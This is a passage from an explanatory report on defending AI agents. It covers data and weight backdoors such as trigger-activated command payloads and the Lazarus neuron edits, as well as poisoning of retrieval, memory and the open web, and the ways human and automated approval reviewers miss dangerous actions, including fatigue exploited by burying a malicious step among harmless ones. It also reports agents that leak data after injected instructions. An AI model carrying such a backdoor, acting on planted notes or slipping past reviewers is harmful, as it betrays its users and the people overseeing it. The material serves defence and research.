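Larger models were more vulnerable on average on every measure, but individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs. The finding that the ordinary trigger worked far better than the rare one at 4 billion parameters is much more certain, since the ordinary trigger's worst run reached 87.9% and the rare trigger's best run reached 20.0%.

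The backdoor was also well hidden. The finished models never produced the payload on a set of ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on requests that resembled the rare-trigger tests but lacked the trigger. Models trained without poison never produced it. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, they exactly matched the reference command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9% for the clean model.

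Clean post-training did more to reveal the backdoor than to remove it, so testing the model before post-training would have been misleading. With the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's any-of-32 figure was only 0.4% after pretraining, but it rose to 13.1% once the model had learned the format of a conversation. The later steps barely changed it.

The way the poison was written made a large difference. Some documents imitated transcripts of an agent responding to the trigger, while others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. In a model with 4 billion parameters and with the ordinary trigger, prose reached 92.7% and transcripts 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief, which later training on good examples does not correct. This is a problem for defenders because a filter can detect fake transcripts much more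 easily than false statements in technical documents.

The experiment counted the commands that the model wrote but did not run them. A second model judged a sample of the successful outputs and rated 98.5% of those for the ordinary trigger, and 93.7% of those for the rare one, as commands that would work as written. Whether the commands would do damage depends on what the system's design lets the agent access.

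### What 32 tries conceal

If each try independently had the same chance *p* of producing the payload, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^32. For the rare trigger at 4 billion parameters, *p* is 1.8%, which gives about 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests. The payload appeared in roughly one in six tries on those requests and never appeared on the other nine-tenths.

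Hu and colleagues chose 32 tries because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker may need only one success. This is a reasonable way to measure the threat from an attacker who does not care which victim is hit. The single-try figure is more useful to a company that wants to know the risk in one particular task, and it was still about one in two for the ordinary trigger on the largest model.

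### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share?

A year earlier, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute had pretrained models of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models in all, varying the amount of clean data for the smaller ones.

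The team measured how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

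Growing datasets protect the developer if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to write more documents as the dataset grows. If an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, growth helps the attacker, who has more places to plant the same few documents. The table shows how quickly the two requirements diverge, using Souly and colleagues' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

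| Size of training data | Poison needed at a fixed 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens | 0.00042% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 0.000042% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 0.0000042% |

The 2026 study cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. Its three models differed in size but trained on the same amount of text, so the share, the headline 0.1%, and the number of poisoned documents were the same for all three.

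Some smaller runs in the appendix come closer to a test, because each model had a dataset suited to its size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the any-of-32 success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one. A separate run with the same number of documents gave 0.8% for the largest. Neither theory predicts this pattern. Much of the pattern may be noise, because each figure comes from a single training run, and runs with identical settings differed severalfold elsewhere in the study.

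The two studies disagree about whether 250 documents are enough, but they tested for different outcomes. Hu and colleagues never saw the payload in five runs with 250 documents. Their documents were much shorter than Souly's, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text. A fairer comparison is their run with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than Souly's 250. In that run, the rare trigger worked at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries.

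That is still far weaker than the gibberish attack, probably because an exact command is harder to learn than gibberish and the agent backdoor had to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues measured their main attack straight after pretraining, and warned that more complex behaviour might need more poison. So the results do not conflict, but a developer cannot assume that an attack on an agent needs 0.1% of the data, or that 250 documents would be enough.

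Neither study tested models as large as today's leading ones. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because poisoning was more successful on larger models in their tests. This is an extrapolation from models of up to 4 billion parameters. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on selected high-quality text, and nobody has established how that affects the poison.

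### Poisoned fine-tuning data and altered weights

Many more companies fine-tune a model than pretrain one. Souly and colleagues tested poisoning during fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. A company therefore cannot count on adding clean data to dilute the effect of poisoned examples.

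In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues examine coding agents and describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which means that the attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so a victim may handle their own data correctly and still start from a model that someone else has poisoned.

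Another Microsoft team showed that an attacker does not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, can give a capable agent a hidden payload. The technique, called Lazarus, uses neurons that are rarely active. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes how the researchers made these neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date set off the payload during a routine task.

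Lazarus tampers with a model's weights rather than poisoning its training data, so an attacker needs write access to the weights. An attacker could get that access through a stolen account or by breaking into the systems that build or store the model, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### What each defence assumes

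The defences differ mainly in what the defender must have and what must be true for them to work. None of those in the table requires the defender to know the trigger in advance.

| Defence | What the defender must have | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The data, before training | Poisoned documents look different from clean ones |
| Data provenance | A record of where each document came from | The trusted sources are clean |
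| Comparing weights | The original weights | The original model was clean |
| Trigger search | The model's weights | The backdoor leaves recognisable signs |
| Backdoor removal | The weights, and sometimes control of training | The method finds the parts that carry the backdoor |

Filtering can fail even when it catches most of the poisoned documents. If an attack works once 250 documents get through, and the attacker plants 25,000, the filter must catch more than 99% of them without discarding too much genuine text. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose, which makes them hard to tell apart from genuine documents. If the trigger is ordinary too, the filter has no strange string to look for.

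Provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it, lets a developer prefer trusted sources and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad, without having to recognise the poison itself. But an accurate record of where a web page came from does not show that its content is safe. Provenance is stronger for weights, where it is used to check whether a file has changed since the developer released it. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to derive from. Pogorelec explains that legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places.

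This comparison would catch Lazarus but not a backdoor that was already in the original model. Advanced AI agents can also spot suspicious edits when asked to look, but Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher on the project, cautions that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted by Pogorelec).

Trigger search tries to find a backdoor without a clean copy. Microsoft published such a scanner in February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it relies partly on the tendency of poisoned models to reproduce their poisoning data, including the trigger. It also looks for a distinctive pattern in how a model processes a trigger, after which the model's output becomes much less random. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

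The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who rents a model over the internet cannot use it. It also detects backdoors without removing them, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the main remedy is to throw the model away. A more basic problem is that a trigger need not be a string. AISLE experimented with concept triggers, where the model responds to many small cues about the situation. These are harder to train, but they contain no single phrase that a search could find.

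The evidence is mixed on whether further clean training removes backdoors that the scanner misses. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In Hu and colleagues' study, clean post-training left the agent backdoor largely intact. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

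Methods built for removal do better. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian article whose title means "Your AI may be booby-trapped", describes three:

- One works on the small sets of extra parameters that many companies add when they fine-tune a model. It finds the directions in those parameters that carry the backdoor's influence and cancels them. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%.
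- Another steers the backdoor into a separate block of the model during training, and the developer switches that block off before release. In most tests, success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The defender has to control the training, so this cannot clean a model that somebody else has already poisoned.
- A third needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. Researchers plant backdoors of their own in several copies of the suspect model, see which components change each time, and suppress those components. A little ordinary training then restores the quality of the answers. The method assumes that the unknown backdoor relies on the same components as the planted ones.

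A success rate of 10% may still be too high. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 32 of them would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that real attempts are far from independent, so the true rate could be much lower. Even so, a removal method should be tested with repeated attempts before anyone relies on it. Since no check on the data gives a guarantee, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run.

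The company with the invoice assistant can do little about the pretraining of a model it did not build, but it does control the decision log. It can record which supplier each example came from and keep every earlier version of the model, so that after a bad month it can trace the examples responsible and restore an earlier version. It could also limit how many examples any one supplier contributes to a round of retraining. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, this limit should help more than collecting extra data, although a thief who controls several suppliers' mailboxes could reach the limit through each one.

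## How can an attacker poison what a deployed system looks up and remembers?

The invoice assistant consults the supplier records and stored corrections whenever it handles an invoice, so an attacker who plants a false entry in either can affect the next proposal without waiting for the monthly retraining. An attacker with no access to training can do this by getting text into something the system searches, which may be as easy as sending an email or publishing a web page.

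### Getting a document selected and believed

Engineers call the usual arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It works like this:

1. Software splits the stored documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way.
3. The software selects the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
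4. It adds those passages to the model's input, and the model answers from them.

According to *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of attacks on this arrangement, a planted document must meet two conditions: the software must select it for the question the attacker is targeting, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Strings of random characters can meet the first condition but not the second.

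To meet the first condition, the attack's code starts each planted passage with the target question itself, as Kumar and Sahaym (2026) explain in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The rest of the passage supports a false answer. The passage contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for prompt injection has little to detect. The attack used five planted passages per question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Kumar and Sahaym put the success rate at over 90% and note that some later attacks need only one passage. A large collection gives little protection, because a planted passage competes mainly with other passages on the same subject.

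A more recent experiment, *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), measured the second condition on its own. It used four artificial webs with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from their training. Six OpenAI models answered 587 questions ten times each, both with and without one false article at the top of their first search results. The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models could keep searching, and several independent articles supported the truth, while the false claim typically appeared in only one. But the models rarely searched further and remained confident in their wrong answers.

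The researchers put the false article at the top themselves, so these figures don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there. Accuracy also counts every wrong answer as a failure, even if it isn't the one the attacker wanted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

A single malicious input can do lasting damage if the agent has memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email which falsely implies that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the instruction as the user's preference and keep leaking every invoice long after the email has left its input.

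For a false note to work, the system has to save it, recall it in a later session, and act on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage separately on six models. The attacker could only add text to a document that the user gave the assistant, and could not see the user's memory or take part in later conversations. An automated search found wording that worked across many documents and false notes. The researchers then tested this wording on 700 pairs of documents and notes. In 500 pairs, the note concerned the assistant's conversation, such as a preference for a brand, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload files.

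The table covers assistants that write their own notes. The last column gives the share of later sessions on a related subject in which the assistant acted on the false note, given that the note was in its input.

| Model | Stored a false conversation note | Stored a false action note | Acted on a recalled action note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
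| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Recall depended heavily on the subject of the request. The software recalled action notes for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. For all three stages together, the success rate on related requests was 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation notes and 3.0% to 66.0% for action notes, depending on the model. On unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%.

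The differences are partly due to document formatting and memory tools, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false notes when the researchers gave it formatting and tools like those of Claude or Gemini. They also tried 25 attacks on each of the live ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so these results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but do not show how common it is.

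Yang and colleagues instead compared five open-source memory systems, the software that decides what an agent stores and recalls. They ran an agent on the model GPT-5.6 Luna with each system, added an attacker's text to one tool result, and followed the agent through its later tasks. With plainly worded text, the agent showed the behaviour the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Wording tuned to each memory system raised this to between 30% and 71%.

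A test that covers only one session can badly understate the danger. With the memory system Graphiti, the tuned wording worked in 4% of runs during the session where the agent first read it, but in 30% of runs it worked in some later session. The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The attacker's behaviour then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with one memory system. With the memory system Memora, however, it still appeared at least once in 45% of runs.

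### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses already try to plant such notes as a form of marketing. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days of checking links in emails, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. Website owners can add such a button by installing a ready-made plug-in.

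These are counts of attempts. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred when it retested. It advises security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That should find the existing buttons, but a company could easily reword its request to avoid those terms.

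The planted note may also help people other than the company that planted it. Many of the sites had comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers write in the comments.

### Seeding the open web

An attacker can also publish material online and wait for assistants to find it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and an American research group warned in February 2025 that they seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts their 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company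 that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, soon disputed this figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. Almost all the Pravda citations they found came from questions about obscure claims. They blamed data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little.

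Newer studies are larger but do not agree on a single figure. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. But the Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers.

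How often assistants use sources tied to hostile states can also vary with language. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The share did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search.

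These results are consistent if the effect is small for ordinary questions and large for obscure ones. They do not show that the network has changed any model through its training, because a chatbot can also find the same claims by searching the web.

A data void can still be part of an attack, because an attacker may be able to choose the topic. Suppose the company let the invoice assistant look up new suppliers online. A thief could invent a supplier and publish web pages about it. The thief would not need millions of articles, because the assistant would find no other pages about that supplier.

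### When a mistake becomes a precedent

A system that learns from its own past can turn one successful deception into many. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, describe a loop in which a false input changes an agent's decision, the decision changes something outside the agent, and the agent later reads the result as new information. In the invoice assistant, the loop might run as follows:

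1. In March a thief sends a false invoice for "emergency maintenance", and the assistant proposes payment.
2. The clerk approves it, so the false invoice joins the examples for that month's retraining.
3. In April the assistant is a little more likely to propose paying similar invoices, and the supplier's record now shows an earlier payment that makes them look normal.

How far this spreads depends on how many further mistakes each mistake causes. Suppose each wrongly approved invoice leads to an average of *r* more the following month. One initial mistake then grows to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … wrong approvals. If *r* is 0.5, the total levels off at two, but if *r* is above 1, the number of new wrong approvals grows every month until somebody intervenes. A clerk keeps *r* low by checking each invoice against the delivery, and *r* rises if the clerk relies on the assistant's proposal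 and the payment history instead.

The company can weaken the loop by keeping an approval out of the training data until somebody has matched the invoice to goods or work received. It should also leave out payments made under the small-payment rule, because no person judged those and the model would learn from its own proposals as if the clerk had confirmed them.

Memory can create the same loop within days. When an agent acts on a false note, the memory system may record that session, including the action. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. In later tasks where the software recalled the attacker's text, it drew at least partly on copies 18% to 40% of the time when the wording was plain, and 37% to 63% of the time when the wording was tuned. The researchers suggest that several matching notes can make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement.

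### Keeping bad records out and limiting their reach

The evidence that filters can remove poisoned documents before the model reads them is weaker than it looks. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations. In eight, the poison demonstrably contained the target question word for word, and in five others it was recognisable by its length or repetition. When they deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages, the search software still selected 93% of them, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the evaluations also failed to report how many genuine documents the filter would block at the setting it actually used, and a filter that catches all the poison is still no use if it blocks too many genuine documents.

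Memory needs its own protection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents that store and recall memories more readily are easier to exploit. Yang and colleagues point to a further problem exposed by *MemPoison* (2026), which is that a filter that checks each note as the system writes it can admit notes that become harmful only in combination or after a later trigger.

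Instructing a model not to store notes from outside documents works well for some models. Pulipaka and colleagues refined such an instruction by automated trial and error. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro stored no false notes, even when the attacker adapted the attack's wording to the instruction. For Kimi-K2.6, the instruction cut the rate at which it stored false conversation notes from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%.

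Labelling each record with its source gives the system a more reliable basis for deciding what to trust, provided the model does not control the labels. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that ordinary software must attach and check these labels, since an attacker can write any label inside the text. Labels must also survive summarising. If the assistant writes a note partly from a supplier's email, the note should carry the supplier's label. Otherwise the supplier's claim comes to look like the clerk's own correction. The label lets the company refuse any change to bank details that is based on an email.

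Separate stores for each user stop one user from poisoning or reading another's notes. Bhattarai and Vu describe a laboratory assistant that learns one scientist's methods and then reveals that scientist's unpublished work to a colleague. Poisoning another user's notes may take no special access. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories, with a success rate of 98.2%. But separation doesn't protect against a false document that the victim's own assistant reads, which is how the attacks in Pulipaka and colleagues' study worked. For the invoice assistant, separating the notes by supplier would be more useful, because a note from one supplier's invoice could then never affect another's.

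Expiry dates limit how long a bad note can do harm, which matters more for some memory systems than others. In tests with up to 60 tasks, Yang and colleagues saw the attacker's influence fade in four systems, but with Letta it still affected around 15% of later tasks even after more than 30 of them. An expiry date fails if the agent keeps making fresh copies of the note, so each copy should keep the original's date. Useful notes expire too, so the clerk has to repeat some corrections.

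Requiring agreement between independent sources would defeat a single planted document, but models do not apply this check reliably. In Shah and Ozgur's test, the models still went wrong when the true articles outnumbered the false one, so software or a person has to enforce the rule. Independence is also hard to judge, since 150 websites republishing the same story count as one source, and in a data void there may be no second source. For a change of bank details, the company could call the supplier on the phone number in the original contract. This is a far better check than emails or web pages, however many agree, because the attacker would have had to tamper with the phone number before the contract was signed.

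### Tracing and undoing a bad record

Deleting a false note may leave its effects in place. Suppose the company discovers in June that a correction the assistant stored in March was false. To undo its effects, the company has to follow it everywhere it went:

| Where the effects are | What the company needs on record | How to undo them |
|---|---|---|
| Other stored notes | Which notes and documents the assistant had read when it wrote each one | Delete or rewrite the affected notes |
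| Payments | Which notes were in the input for each proposal | Check the payments again and try to recover the false ones |
| Decision log | Which proposal each example came from | Remove or correct the examples |
| The model | Which examples went into each version | Go back to the last clean version and retrain it without them |

Few systems can restore their memory to an earlier state, an ability called rollback. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They found far more research on storing and recalling information than on governing or repairing it. They also warn that a deleted record can survive in whatever the system derived from it, such as a summary.

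This kind of tracing will flag too many tasks, because a note can be in the model's input without affecting the result. In Yang and colleagues' tests with plain wording, the attacker's behaviour appeared in roughly a quarter of the tasks where the software recalled the poison, and in only 14% with one memory system. A company that rechecked every such task would check at least four for each one that went wrong. That is manageable for a note tied to one supplier, but not for a general note that the assistant recalls for every invoice.

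Rollback also needs protection, and Ding and colleagues list it as a new point of attack. An attacker who could trigger it might restore a false note that the company had deleted, or erase a genuine correction. Rollback also can't recover money that has already left the account. The company has to ask the bank to recover it, and its chances depend largely on how quickly it can identify the false payments.

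## Why do human and automated reviewers approve actions they should refuse?

Many of the defences described so far end with a reviewer checking an action before it takes effect. The company with the invoice assistant relies on its clerk to refuse false invoices. The clerk might approve one because it is the eightieth proposal of the afternoon, because the screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not that the bank details changed yesterday, or because a thief is on the telephone insisting that the payment is overdue.

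These causes need different remedies, so they are worth distinguishing. Fewer requests would help a tired clerk, but not one whose screen leaves out the change of bank details. Showing the clerk more information does little good if the thief supplied it.

### People compared with an automated check

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to require the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began switching individual and team customers to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's case for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

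The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

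Anthropic was justifying a product change, and the test's design may have made the check look better. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have approved commands more readily than they would at work. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure false alarms, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff.

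Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

One might hope that people and software make different mistakes, so that together they catch nearly everything. The experiment's results give little support to this:

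| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people too. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have refused about 16 (13.6%) if their errors had been independent of the check's. Together, people and the check caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with the 90.5% expected from independent errors.

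A threat model that multiplies two reviewers' miss rates will therefore tend to overestimate how much they catch together. The error is small here because people who catch so little could not have added much anyway. A reviewer who caught half of what the check missed would have raised the total caught to about 94%, so a second review can be worth having if the person reviews carefully.

### How much of this is fatigue?

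Approval fatigue is a decline in a reviewer's attention as routine requests pile up. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. The automated check performed consistently throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who had answered 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

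Even taken at face value, the decline explains little of the gap between people and the check. Early in a session, the testers already approved about five in six dangerous commands. If they had kept up their early performance, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%, so rest breaks alone would not have closed the gap.

Habits formed over months may matter more than tiredness within an hour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest.

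People who are careful in one kind of review aren't reliably careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different.

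Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that a company should not expect much from a training session about approval fatigue, though it doesn't mean that warnings make people careless.

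If attention is limited, asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer was tested on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer tired after 25 requests, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%.

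An attacker can exploit such a limit by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the attacker adds 50 harmless actions and the system sends 88% of them for review, the reviewer answers 44 requests before the malicious one arrives. That is 19 over capacity, so the chance of a wrong approval is about 40%. If the system sent only 26% of harmless actions for review, the attacker would need about 100 of them to tire the same reviewer.

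This simulation involved no people, and its results follow from the curve that Turan assumed. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point, because even fresh testers were far from perfect. The attack is still plausible against the invoice assistant. A thief who controls several suppliers' mailboxes could send a burst of dull, genuine-looking invoices on the last Friday of the month and put the false one near the end.

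Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had three reviewers, all language models, label the 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character. Their kappa was 0.52, usually called moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic character called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the result mostly shows how much the verdict depends on a reviewer's appetite for risk. Because the reviewers were models, it does not measure how much people agree. A company that wants consistent decisions therefore has to tell its reviewers which actions to refuse.

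### Fewer and larger decisions

An obvious remedy for too many requests is to ask about fewer, more important things. Anthropic's usage data seem encouraging but are inconclusive. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work but only 3% of its requests for single actions. It is easier to form an opinion about a plan than about a line of code, and people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the higher rejection rate does not mean that they spot danger more often. Most single requests are also harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

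Letting an agent work on provisional changes can reduce the number of decisions the user has to make. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that holds back everything an agent changes until the user accepts or discards the whole batch. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes looked like part of the job, and the user had to find them in the final list.

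Holding changes back works only for effects that somebody can still undo. Once an agent has read a password and sent it elsewhere, no review can undo the leak, so the file system requires approval before it allows access to sensitive files. Similarly, the company could hold the day's payments until five o'clock, but it can't take them back after they are sent.

Other experiments suggest that people do not always decide better when they make fewer decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own rules in advance. The group that wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decisions to them, and most of the overreaching actions went ahead because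 a person explicitly approved them. In another study in the same review, 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end.

Approving eighty payments with a single button is worse than deciding on each one with care. Grouping the payments by what the clerk has to judge would help more. The clerk could approve routine invoices that match an order and a delivery as a batch, but would decide separately on each new supplier or change of bank details, on a screen that appears perhaps twice a day.

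### Requests that do not show their consequences

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still have no way to judge it. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which AI coding agents had damaged or leaked files or could have done so. User review was a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, so no review took place. In 31, the request did not show the user what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups.

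People do not report every incident, so these shares are weak evidence of how common each failure is. They do show that "the user approved it" covers very different situations. Users who turned off approval requests were often avoiding hundreds of them per session, so fatigue partly explains the missing review. Other requests gave users too little information to judge what they were approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

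Sometimes a request is accurate and harmless by itself, and the danger comes from what happened earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example similar to the invoice assistant in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction injected into a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

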